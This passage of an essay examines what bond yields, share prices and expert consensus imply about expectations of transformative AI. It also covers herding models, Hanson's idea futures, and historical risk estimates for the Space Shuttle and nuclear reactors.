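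|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 7.7 |

An even chance of transformation within ten years would add about 7 points to the 10-year rate, an obvious rise. But a 25 percent chance within 30 years would add only one point to the 30-year rate, and many other things can move it that much. The argument is therefore much stronger against confident expectations of imminent transformation than against a substantial chance of it within a few decades. Chow and colleagues also thought the case was clearest against the shortest timelines, of up to ten years.

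Rates have risen since. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded on March 31, 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still saw no sign that investors expected anything like 30 percent growth, though he said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5 percent. The increase since the end of 2022 is about what a 30 percent chance of transformation within 30 years would produce, but that doesn't mean AI caused it.

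### How well growth and fear explain past rates

Chow and colleagues cited the economist Tyler Cowen's "Third Law", that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong", and blamed such errors partly on poor measurement. Economists usually take the yield on an ordinary bond and subtract a guess about future inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on these bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But these periods overlap, so the sample contains few independent observations. Britain's data, for example, begin in the mid-1980s and cover fewer than two separate 20-year periods.

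*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) presented better evidence, using professional forecasts for 89 countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of growth over the next ten years by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by about half a point on average. If that relationship held far outside the data, 30 percent growth would raise rates by about 15 points. But changes in expected growth never explained more than a tenth of the changes in rates. Growth probably affects interest rates, but it is one influence among many.

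There is less evidence about extinction because nobody has a record of how its probability changed. Chow and colleagues relied on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but the people studied had families and neighbors who would live on. Research on fear of nuclear war would be more relevant, but Chow and colleagues described its findings inconsistently. They wrote in their post that people who feared nuclear war saved less, but reported mostly the opposite in their paper.

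They preferred bonds to shares because extinction and growth push share prices in different directions, and growth alone can push them either way. Take the earlier $100 share, with a $3 dividend growing at 2 percent a year and a required return of 5 percent. If AI raises dividend growth to 4 percent and θ is 1, the required return also rises by two points and the share is still worth $100. If θ is 2, the required return rises to 9 percent and the share falls to $60. If θ is 0.5, the share rises to $150. The company that builds transformative AI might also be private, or a government might seize its profits.

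### When faster growth lowers interest rates

The formula assumes that everyone gets richer together. Chow and colleagues accepted that rates would rise less if only a few people gained, but thought the difference would be small because those few would own most of the wealth and their wish to spend early would dominate. In Caleb Maresca's model, unequal gains matter so much that the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, according to the summary in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog that Cowen co-writes. In the model, AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the people who set the price of bonds see their wages threatened and want safe savings.

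Another difficulty is that "economic growth" can take different forms, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected. Philip Trammell has shown that if growth keeps bringing new goods, an extra dollar can stay valuable however rich people become. Someone who expects to be able to buy 50 more years of health in 2050 has an excellent reason to save. Rates might also stay unchanged if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbors'. Chow and colleagues discuss these exceptions in their paper (latest version June 2026). None of the exceptions applies to the risk of extinction, which raises the interest rate in every model they consider.

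Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) quotes Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity. Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh thinks AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates.

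### Bond yields when new models come out

If investors learn something about AI's future when a company releases a new model, bond yields should move around that date. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested this on US government bonds. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outsiders had early access to some models, and lasted for about six weeks afterward.

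To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones. They calculated that chance would produce a result as extreme about 4 percent of the time in a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, after allowing for the many bonds they tested. In a window of 30 days on each side, the figure was 13 percent, too high to rule out chance.

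They then sorted the releases using forecasts from Metaculus. Its users' median date for the arrival of general AI moved closer around 17 releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 that seemed to be good news about the pace of progress. Yields did not rise around the other 13, possibly because those weren't really bad news. Metaculus users' estimate of the chance of human-level AI before 2040 rose slightly, on average, even around those releases.

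Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" when it introduced an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study. That answer relied on a simple model in which yields fall because investors expect slower growth, or because they see a smaller chance of extinction or extreme abundance. Yields fell in both versions of the study, but Andrews and Farboodi now give more weight to other explanations and conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously.

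They had good reason to, because the simple model gives implausible numbers. It implies that the average release reduced the yearly chance of extinction or abundance by 0.098 percentage points, if growth expectations did not change. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 2.93 points, but the 30-year real rate was only 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. If 2.93 points of that rate had been compensation for such risks, impatience and ordinary growth together would have contributed about −1.3 points.

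Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary bonds with inflation-linked ones. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability alone should leave their relative price the same. The relative price of long-dated bonds did change, so something else must have affected it.

The unequal gains that Maresca describes are one possible explanation. Another is that AI enriches wealthy shareholders, who save much of the money in safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose a third, that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this in the price of insurance against an American default.

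Christensen and Rudebusch checked the result with much shorter windows, three days around each of 26 AI releases, because longer windows let in more unrelated news. They also found that yields fell, with the 10-year inflation-linked yield dropping by about one percentage point in total, or 0.04 points per release. Their four estimates of the long-run real rate fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points in total around releases, but rose by about 1.2 points overall from their lows in 2020 and 2021. News of this kind was therefore probably not what raised interest rates this decade. The estimates also fell nearly as much around the Federal Reserve's meetings, so the pattern was not unique to AI releases.

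This evidence weakens the original argument, because if good news about AI lowers long-term rates, a low rate can't show that investors doubt AI. The argument still has force for the most extreme scenario, in which nearly everyone becomes rich within a few years, but much less for growth of 5 or 10 percent that goes mainly to shareholders.

### Whether anyone could profit from being right

Chow and colleagues suggested that readers who thought bond prices were wrong could borrow cheaply or bet that rates would rise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, objected that even someone certain of this could not profit from it in the short term. A correct forecast about 2040 is not enough to predict bond prices next year.

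Suppose she sells short $100 worth of 30-year zero-coupon bonds, which make a single payment at the end. If the yield rises by two points, the bonds fall to $55 and she gains about 45 percent. But if the yield first falls by one point, the bonds rise to $135 and she is down 35 percent. Her lender can then force her to close the position before the yield rises. Moves of this size are not unusual; the 30-year real rate rose by more than 1.6 points between March and December 2022.

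Someone who made this trade at the end of 2022 would have gained about 29 percent by March 2026, before the cost of holding the position. But if Christensen and Rudebusch are right, she was lucky, because news about AI did not cause the rise in yields. A trader who shorted bonds before each model release, expecting good news about AI to raise yields, would have lost money on average.

Some critics also argue that savers, not traders, set long-term rates. A hedge fund can push up yields for a while by selling bonds, but pension funds and people saving for retirement will buy them. Yields stay high only if many people decide to save less. Chow and colleagues point out that rates can rise even when consumers are short-sighted, as long as traders in financial markets look ahead. But these traders profit only if other people change their behavior, or come to expect such a change, while the traders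 still hold their positions.

People who are convinced that transformation is coming need a lot of money to move bond prices by themselves. If investors have logarithmic utility, as in Blume and Easley's simplest example, a bond's price is the wealth-weighted average of their valuations. If people with 5 percent of all wealth see a 90 percent chance that transformation will make a 30-year bond worthless, and everyone else sees no chance, the yield rises by only 0.15 points. Market selection can't correct the majority's error in time either, because extinction would ruin both groups at once.

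An investor who bets correctly on extinction also can't spend her winnings after it happens. She has to collect and spend the money beforehand, which requires other people to become frightened early enough. Borrowing avoids this problem because she gets the money first. If she could borrow $100,000 for 30 years at a real rate of 2.75 percent, she could spend it now and would owe about $226,000 in today's money at the end if humanity survived. But few lenders offer individuals such terms without collateral. And even if she thinks humanity has only a 10 percent chance of surviving, she would still have to repay the loan if it did.

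These objections are much weaker against the forecast of explosive growth. If growth starts to accelerate and humanity survives, the evidence will accumulate in public, yields may rise, and traders who shorted bonds can collect any profit. Low rates are therefore better evidence against an imminent growth explosion than against extinction. The conditions that let mispricing last are extreme in the case of extinction, because a trader who correctly predicts it can't be paid once it happens.

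### Cowen's challenge to short the market

For years Cowen has asked people who predict an AI catastrophe whether they are shorting the market, and he repeated the challenge in August 2026. If they are right and the evidence is as clear as they think, other investors should eventually see it too, and share prices should fall before the catastrophe. Someone who expects that fall but doesn't bet on it may be less confident than she sounds.

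The usual reply to Cowen is that short sellers can't collect if everyone is dead. That is correct, but they could still profit from a panic before the disaster. A better reply is that there may be no panic. AI companies' profits and share prices could keep growing until shortly before a disaster. If shares return 4 percentage points a year more than cash, a short seller falls behind by roughly that much every year she waits. If humanity survives and nobody panics, she loses money.

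Shorting the market therefore makes sense only for people who also believe that investors will become alarmed while there is still time to spend the winnings. Cowen's challenge is a fair test for people who hold both beliefs, but a poor one for someone who expects a sudden catastrophe after a long boom, because that person might sensibly own AI shares in the meantime.

Prices do respond to some disasters. Chow and colleagues cite a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which found that shares fell further in companies whose headquarters were more exposed to Soviet missiles. But an investor who sold those shares and bought others could hope to survive a limited nuclear exchange and be richer afterward. That trade could not pay off in an extinction, because no city would be safer than another and no shares would keep their value.

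### Whether AI shares are too expensive

Other critics make nearly the opposite charge, that investors expect too much from AI. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, argued in April that the AI bubble had reached its peak. He pointed to cash shortages at AI companies, a developing price war, trouble in private lending to software firms and data centers, and rising energy costs and interest rates. All of these can hurt shareholders, but higher energy costs and interest rates would also hurt many companies whose shares were fairly priced. Storm's case rests mainly on his forecast that AI's effect on productivity will be disappointing, and a fall in share prices wouldn't prove that forecast right.

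Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, infer companies' expectations from their spending. The big technology firms invested about $380 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 percent return, the 2025 spending alone has to bring in about $100 billion a year after running costs. They conclude that such investment makes sense only if companies expect high growth, though with a lot of uncertainty. This is hard to reconcile with the view that markets have dismissed transformative AI, although growth can be high enough to pay for data centers and still be far below 30 percent.

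De Long argues in his newsletter that the big platform companies are investing in AI largely to protect the profits they already make, in case a rival uses it to take their customers. If he is right, Wachter and Wachter's inference is less secure. A company might sensibly spend $100 billion to protect a business worth $500 billion even if AI never earns it an extra dollar. Several companies doing this at once could build far more than customers will pay for, without any of them acting irrationally.

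De Long also separates shareholders' returns from the technology's value to everyone else. Railway investors often lost money on lines that people used for generations, and AI could likewise be very useful while competition passes most of the benefit to its users. AI shares could then be too expensive even if AI transforms the economy. Bonds could be mispriced at the same time, since their yields depend on future consumption across the whole economy and on the risk of human extinction.

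The noise-trader model gives a reason to doubt that share prices will settle the argument quickly. In February 2026, the research firm Citrini published a fictional memo dated June 2028, describing an economy in which AI had replaced so many office workers that consumer spending collapsed. Share prices fell at about the same time, and some observers blamed the memo. Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look, though he doubted that the memo's economics held together. If he is right about the economics and the memo did move prices, many investors traded at once on a story that contained no new information about what any company was worth.

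## Which parts of the reasoning carry over to expert consensus

To learn how dangerous a technology is, governments and newspapers ask what most specialists think and rarely consult bond prices. This consensus has no price and nobody can trade against it, so the noise-trader model can't apply to it directly. But many of the model's parts have counterparts among experts, and some of its reasoning still applies.

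### Matching the parts

| In the 1990 model | Among experts |
|---|---|
| Price | The view most specialists state, such as the median answer in a survey |
| Fundamental value | The answer that the evidence will eventually support |
| Noise trader | Someone whose stated view adds no information, perhaps because he is copying others |
| Arbitrageur | A dissenter with better evidence |
| Capital | Her job, research funds and reputation |
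| Horizon | The time until an employer or funder judges her |
| Settlement | An observation that decides the question |

Fundamental value has the least exact counterpart in expert consensus, because everyone in the 1990 model knows what the asset is worth, while nobody knows the answer to an open scientific question. Hanson uses as the counterpart the opinion that people would converge on after enough evidence and study. He thought most scientific questions get settled, but he wanted historians to check this on a random sample of old questions, since some may have been dropped rather than answered.

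Disagreements about risk are particularly hard to settle by waiting for the outcome. Suppose most specialists give a technology a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and a critic gives it 10 percent. If no catastrophe occurs, the odds that the critic was right fall by only 9 percent. A catastrophe would raise them tenfold, but it might come too late to help her career.

### Six years to be proved right

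Suppose a young researcher is 70 percent confident that her field is wrong about something. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that new evidence will settle the question, and her university will decide after six years whether to keep her. The chance that the question is settled by then is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The chance that it is settled in her favor is 70 percent of that, or about 19 percent.

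Being certain, and right to be, would raise her chance only from 19 to 26 percent. A review after 12 years would raise it from 19 to 32 percent, and a 20 percent yearly chance of settlement would raise it to 52 percent. Like the arbitrageur in the 1990 model, she is limited mainly by how long she can wait.

There is a 74 percent chance that the question will still be open at her review, in which case she will depend on what the field believes that year. Opinion may have moved further against her by then even if the evidence hasn't changed, which is the counterpart of noise trader risk. Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs lose clients who can't tell bad luck from incompetence, and a university has the same difficulty judging a specialist's work. It usually asks other specialists, who may be the people she disagrees with.

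An expert who doubts the consensus is much safer saying nothing than speaking up. If he stays silent, he looks wrong only if the field is proved wrong, and then so does everyone else. Alfred Wegener published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Geologists called it impossible, and he died an outcast in 1930, three decades before they began to take it seriously. Hanson thinks some of his peers probably found the theory plausible but decided that saying so would hurt their careers. Each of them was waiting for others to move first, as Abreu and Brunnermeier's arbitrageurs do.

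The six-year example exaggerates the danger for most researchers, who can also publish conventional work and survive on that. Tenure also protects dissent, much as a lock-up protects a hedge fund from client withdrawals, but a researcher usually has to pass her review before she gets it.

### Why experts may not report what they find

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations may rationally copy each other's investments and ignore substantial private information, even though this is wasteful for everyone else.

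The same model can describe experts who say one after another whether a new technology is safe. Suppose everyone initially thinks it is 60 percent likely to be safe. Half of the experts are good, and their private evidence points the right way 90 percent of the time. The other half's evidence is no better than a coin toss. No expert knows which kind she is, but each wants observers to think she is good.

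The first expert finds evidence of safety and says so, which raises the probability that the technology is safe to 78 percent. The second finds evidence of danger. The two findings cancel out, so her private estimate returns to 60 percent. If observers took experts at their word, she could expect them to put the chance that she is a good expert at 36 percent after a report of danger and 45 percent after a report of safety. She therefore says the technology is safe. Observers realise that she would have said this whatever she had found, so they learn nothing from her, and the third expert faces the same choice as the second.

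A hundred experts may then agree while revealing only the first one's evidence, and there is a 22 percent chance that they are all wrong. If all hundred had reported what they found, the chance of a wrong majority would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

Scharfstein and Stein thought this required good experts to make some of the same mistakes, so that being wrong along with others looks less bad. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that shared mistakes strengthen herding but are necessary only in a special case. In the example, this is when the starting probability is exactly 50 percent. The second expert would then be indifferent between the two reports, and a small extra reason to conform would determine the choice.

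Abhijit Banerjee and others showed in 1992 that people who care only about being right can also herd if they see each other's choices but not each other's evidence, so herding doesn't prove that experts are cowardly either. The second expert in the example still thinks the technology is probably safe, so "safe" is also her honest best guess. But suppose approving a dangerous technology does twice as much harm as approving a safe one does good. With only a 60 percent chance that the technology is safe, she should then advise against approval, but she would still protect her reputation by recommending it.

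Nobody in this example is irrational, so it isn't a noise-trader model. The error is also easier to correct than a noise trader's mood. If researchers publish their data and not just their conclusions, two findings of danger are enough to lower the probability from 78 to 39 percent. So a consensus should be more trustworthy in a field where outsiders can see the evidence behind each opinion.

Short horizons can also affect what people study. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, in *Herd on the Street*, found that speculators who must sell soon may all try to learn the same information, because information that no one else will act on before they sell is of little use to them. The information they share may have nothing to do with the asset's value. A researcher who has to renew a grant has a similar reason to work on whatever her colleagues are already discussing.

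### Hanson's remedy

Hanson complains that academia mainly rewards people for telling a good story, not for being right. Journals, funders and hiring committees go by what insiders think today. He expected people who are disliked but usually right to earn a good informal reputation only in the most experimental fields, where feedback is quick and frequent.

Robin Hanson proposed "idea futures", betting markets on scientific questions whose odds the press and policymakers would treat as the consensus. Wegener could have opened a market on continental drift, to be judged by a body of geologists a century later, and offered to bet at odds that implied a 20 percent chance that the theory was right. Geologists who thought it impossible would have had to accept that figure or bet money to lower it, instead of just ignoring him.

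Hanson designed these markets for questions that are slow and expensive to settle. Bettors could stake shares instead of cash, so their money would keep earning a normal return while they waited. If Wegener had bought contracts at a fifth of their final value and geologists had vindicated him 50 years later, he would have earned about 3.3 percent a year on top of that return.

If a market is too small to pay a judge, it can hold an "audit lottery". Suppose judging costs $5, the market holds $10, and judges may take at most a tenth of what the market holds. The market gambles its $10 for a one-in-five chance of $50. If it wins, a tenth of the money pays the judge. If it loses, every contract becomes worthless and nobody needs a verdict. Traders lose nothing on average, though they bear more risk.

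These devices don't remove the horizon problem. If the price of Wegener's contracts had fallen from 20 cents to 5 by his death in 1930, he would have lost three-quarters of his stake relative to the shares behind it. Hanson pointed out that Wegener's children could have sold the contracts later, and admitted that the money would not make up for years of neglect.

Hanson's *Idea Futures* tells a fictional story with the same difficulty. A graduate student bets on his own theory about neutrinos. The odds start at 30 percent and fall as low as 1 percent, partly because his university bets against him to avoid a political argument. About 15 years after he opened the market, they reach 98 percent. He makes $700,000 on a stake of $20,000, the most his spouse would let him risk. But he never gets an academic job, and the professor who dismissed him keeps tenure. In this story, betting pays a dissenter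 who already has another income but doesn't give him a career in the field.

Hanson also conceded that a bet may earn very little extra return if other investors take decades to recognize their mistake. Someone with more patience could even hold the price at the wrong level until the informed traders gave up. He expected few people to bet that nuclear war would destroy most of civilization, although many might like the insurance.

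### Betting on which studies will replicate

Researchers have since tried Hanson's idea on a question that doesn't take decades to settle. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues reported an attempt to repeat 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, with about five times as many participants as the originals. Before the results were known, 206 psychologists and economists received $100 each to bet on which findings would hold up. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* concluded from the results that the answer to Hanson's question is yes.

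The final prices implied that 63 percent of the studies would replicate, and 13 of the 21, or 62 percent, did. The match was this close partly by luck, because with 21 studies the actual share could easily have been 10 points higher or lower. The ranking is much better evidence, because all 13 studies that replicated had higher prices than all eight that failed. If the prices had carried no information, the chance of this would have been about one in 200,000.

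The traders clearly knew something about these studies that the journals' reputations did not reveal. But the experiment tested idea futures under the conditions where they should work best. The organisers supplied the money, an agreed procedure settled every bet, and nobody had to wait long or risk a career. The experiment doesn't show that a market would have helped Wegener. It also doesn't show that a market was needed to get this result, since a survey of the same people might have done nearly as well. In the forecasting tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, polls that combined people's stated probabilities were about as accurate as markets.

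### Where the comparison fails

The 1990 model's most surprising result, that noise traders can earn more than rational investors, has no counterpart among experts. The result depends on risk lowering the price of an asset that pays a dividend, and an opinion has neither a price nor a dividend. People with conventional views may well have better careers, but that is because their colleagues agree with them. If fear keeps others away from an unpopular question, the few dissenters who persist get the extra reward, since they have less competition for any discovery.

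A dissenter from expert consensus also has no equivalent of short selling. An arbitrageur with enough money can move a price even if no one agrees with her, but a scientist has to persuade other people to change the consensus, and her confidence alone won't persuade them.

Scientists sometimes change their minds when they see new evidence, whereas noise traders in the model can't be talked out of their mood. Evidence also outlasts the person who found it, while a fund that has to close its position stops influencing the price. Wegener's evidence was still in print after his death, and geologists who had never risked anything on his behalf could use it.

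A survey also gives an expert who has studied a question for ten years the same weight as one who has barely considered it, whereas in a market the first can bet more. When critics worried that the rich or the foolish would dominate betting markets, Hanson replied that "markets are not opinion polls", because anyone who uses money to influence a price risks losing that money.

In the coin bets from Blume and Easley's model, the price had moved from 70 cents to 62 after 20 tosses, close to the correct 60, because the accurate trader had most of the money. A survey of the two traders would still have averaged 70 percent.

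Weighting opinions by money isn't always better than counting them equally. A price can reflect the views of people who happen to be rich, while a survey stops one wealthy enthusiast from outvoting a profession. Many statements of consensus come from committees, which give more weight to prominent experts. That resembles a market only if experts become prominent by being right. If Hanson is correct that they often become prominent by being popular, giving them more weight strengthens the existing consensus whether or not it is true.

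### Wrong, but not beatable

Markets can be hard to beat even when prices are wrong. *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies this idea to institutions that have no prices. Yudkowsky wouldn't second-guess the short-term price of a large company's shares, because thousands of skilled people are free to correct an error and would be paid for doing so. But he was willing to believe that the Bank of Japan had cost its country trillions of dollars by creating too little money. The bank's governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody else could change the policy. Investors who saw the mistake could not profit from it, because share prices already reflected the damage.

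By this reasoning, an outsider can be right about an institution's error and still be unable to gain from it or fix it. The usual argument for trusting a price is that someone would already have corrected any error. That argument gives little support to the institution or, for the same reason, to expert consensus. Hardly anyone gets rich by correcting a field's opinion, so an opinion's survival is only weak evidence that it is true. Experts' knowledge may still be a very good reason to believe them.

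Yudkowsky's example is weaker evidence that he could identify the error. He wrote that real output had been falling before the bank began creating much more money in 2013, and that it then grew by 2.3 percent. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official figures and found that output had not been falling, apart from the recession after the financial crisis. It grew by about 2 percent in 2013, with no clear change in the trend. Inflation also stayed below the bank's 2 percent target for most of the next decade.

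Barnett didn't conclude that the bank had been right before 2013, and he didn't strongly disagree with the economist whose views Yudkowsky had followed. If the new policy failed to raise inflation much, it may not have been a good test of those views. But the bank's poor incentives explained only how an error could last, and didn't show that the bank had made one.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had been wrong in other disputes, including one about the causes of obesity, and that he had lost money to a friend who bet on faster progress in AI. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warned about people who notice that a system is flawed, assume they can beat it by caring more about the right goal, and fail.

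### The case for deferring

Anyone who disagrees with the experts in a field has to explain why her judgment should count for more than that of people who know at least as much. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you remember the family piano being in the living room, and your sister remembers it being in the den. She is as honest and observant as you are and lived in the same house, so her memory is a good reason to doubt yours.

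*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) develops this into a strong argument against knowingly disagreeing with anyone. Suppose John and Mary see a car speed away, and John thinks it is five years old while Mary thinks it is three. If Mary believes John is honest and would reason as she does from the same information, she can learn something about what he saw from his estimate. She has no reason to prefer her own impression just because it is hers. If her eyesight is better, both of them should give her impression more weight, but they should still end up agreeing.

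The mathematician Robert Aumann proved a version of this in 1976. Suppose John and Mary have talked until each knows the other's final estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Now imagine someone who knows only that John settled on five and Mary on three. John might have many different private reasons, but his estimate is five in every case consistent with what this person knows, so the average over those cases is also five. The same argument gives three for Mary. Both averages use the same information, so if John and Mary would believe the same things given the same information, their estimates can't differ.

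Later work relaxed most of Aumann's assumptions. John and Mary don't have to be perfect reasoners or completely sure of each other's honesty, because a small doubt justifies only a small disagreement. The assumption that they would draw the same conclusions from the same information matters much more. The argument doesn't apply to Mary if she starts out believing that she reasons better than John.

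Many people seem to believe this about themselves. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders in their field. People object to such self-flattery in others, so Cowen and Hanson conclude that most disagreements are dishonest by the standards of those who disagree. The programmer Hal Finney, whom Yudkowsky quotes, concluded that people should start from the majority view and leave it only for good and convincing reasons.

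The argument for deferring to experts is strong when their opinions are independent. Suppose a critic and nine specialists each have evidence that points to the right answer 70 percent of the time, and all nine disagree with her. If their evidence is independent and neither answer was more likely at the start, the odds against her are about 880 to 1. If the nine are all repeating what one of them found, the odds are even. Much of the dispute about deference therefore depends on how many independent judgments a consensus contains.

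Cowen and Hanson's argument also concerns what people sincerely believe. Experts protecting their reputations may say something different, so the argument supports deferring to their private estimates more strongly than to their public ones. Hanson can therefore distrust academic consensus and think that people disagree too much without contradiction. He wants a more honest consensus for them to defer to, and hopes betting would provide it.

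But a critic can't dismiss nine specialists just by calling them a herd. She would need evidence of herding, such as a difference between their public statements and their anonymous answers, or a chain of citations that leads back to one study. She should also ask whether she has an incentive to dissent, since a contrarian can attract attention that a tenth person agreeing would not.

### What a fallible consensus doesn't tell a critic

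Suppose the critic does find such evidence. In the example of the hundred experts, someone who treated their reports as independent would have been almost certain that the technology was safe. Learning that 99 of them were herding should reduce his confidence to 78 percent. That large drop might justify more testing, but the consensus is still much more likely to be right than wrong.

The mechanism is also no more likely to produce alarm than reassurance. If the first two experts had found evidence of danger, the later ones would have followed them in judging the technology dangerous. In markets, theory sometimes predicts the direction of an error. For example, prices tend to be too high when short selling is expensive. For expert opinion, the direction depends on the field. Specialists have a reason to play down the dangers of an industry they work for, or to play up a danger their grants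 depend on.

Even a critic who knows a consensus is wrong may not have the right alternative. Suppose a field has 100 open questions, and the consensus is wrong on 10 of them. Each question has five critics with different theories, and whenever the consensus is wrong, one of the five is right. Then 10 of the 500 critics are right, or 2 percent. If herding makes the consensus wrong twice as often, the figure rises to 4 percent. The odds are better on a yes-or-no question, where anyone who rejects a false answer must be right, but estimates of risk rarely answer questions of that kind.

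Wegener's case is a misleading guide to these odds because people remember him for having been right. Hanson's other main example is cold fusion. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar, and their supporters complained that the usual channels were too slow for something so important. Physicists were mostly dismissive, as geologists had been of Wegener, but the physicists were right.

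Hanson also admired Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who bet on the weather against a bookmaker that used odds from Britain's meteorological service. For six months Corbyn made about 25 bets a month and won 80 percent of them, but the service still ignored him. He later became well known for denying that humans are changing the climate. His betting record was a good reason to examine his weather forecasts, but not to believe him about climate change.

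## How expert judgments of technological risk have fared

Engineers and scientists often have to judge how dangerous a technology is before they have much experience with it, and a few of those judgments can later be checked against what happened. The equivalent of the lasting mispricing that noise traders cause in a market would be a mistaken view that most specialists held for years despite good evidence against it.

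### The Space Shuttle

After the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the commission that investigated. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' odds, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

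A third estimate came from a federal panel that reviewed launches carrying plutonium. The panel looked at the record of 1,903 earlier solid-fuel rockets and put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 1,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists another early analysis, by Weatherwax, that gave odds of 1 in 35.

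In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk of the early launches. A news report reposted by collectSPACE gives NASA's results as a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight.

| Estimate | Chance of a loss per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 25 flights |
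|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% |
| Federal panel (boosters only) | 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 22% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 52% |
| NASA in 2011 | 1 in 9, then 1 in 10 | 94% |

Challenger's last flight was the program's 25th. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and completed the other 133 missions safely. That record is about 260,000 times as likely if the risk of loss per flight was 1 in 100 as it is if the risk was 1 in 100,000, so the managers were clearly wrong. The 2011 figures may be too pessimistic, because they imply that NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss, as it did.

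NASA's chief engineer told Congress that the managers' figure was a "design objective" that the agency had set by engineering judgment, so it was hardly a forecast. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones traces this attitude to the moon program of the 1960s. One analysis gave Apollo less than a 5 percent chance of success, and NASA's administrator stopped such work because he thought the numbers could do irreparable harm. Apollo then succeeded, which made risk analysts look too pessimistic and helped lead NASA to the much worse mistake of underestimating the shuttle's risk.

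Because the engineers disagreed with their managers, this was not a mistaken consensus among specialists. But the engineers probably underestimated the danger too. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that the risk before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time, because nobody fully appreciated the danger of hot gas leaking past the booster seals, which destroyed Challenger, or of foam falling from the fuel tank, which destroyed Columbia. As late as 1998, a NASA analysis put the risk at 1 in 234. The underestimate does look like a shared error, and it lasted more than twenty years. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights and dropped significantly only after events such as the two accidents.

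Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made Challenger's boosters, warned about their seals six months before the accident. His memo, quoted in *40 years after Challenger* from The Public's Radio, predicted "a catastrophe of the highest order" if the company didn't fix them. The night before the launch, he and several colleagues argued unsuccessfully against flying in the cold. After he testified to the commission investigating the accident, coworkers shunned him, and he left the company and never worked on rockets again. The company demoted Allan McDonald, another engineer who had objected, and restored him only after members of Congress intervened.

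The young researcher in the earlier example, who doubts her field, mainly risked getting proof too late for her review. Boisjoly lost his career even though he had his proof within six months.

### Reactor accidents

In 1972 the American government asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how often reactors would have serious accidents. His team used fault trees, in which an analyst starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, works back through every combination of broken parts and human errors that could cause it, and combines their probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

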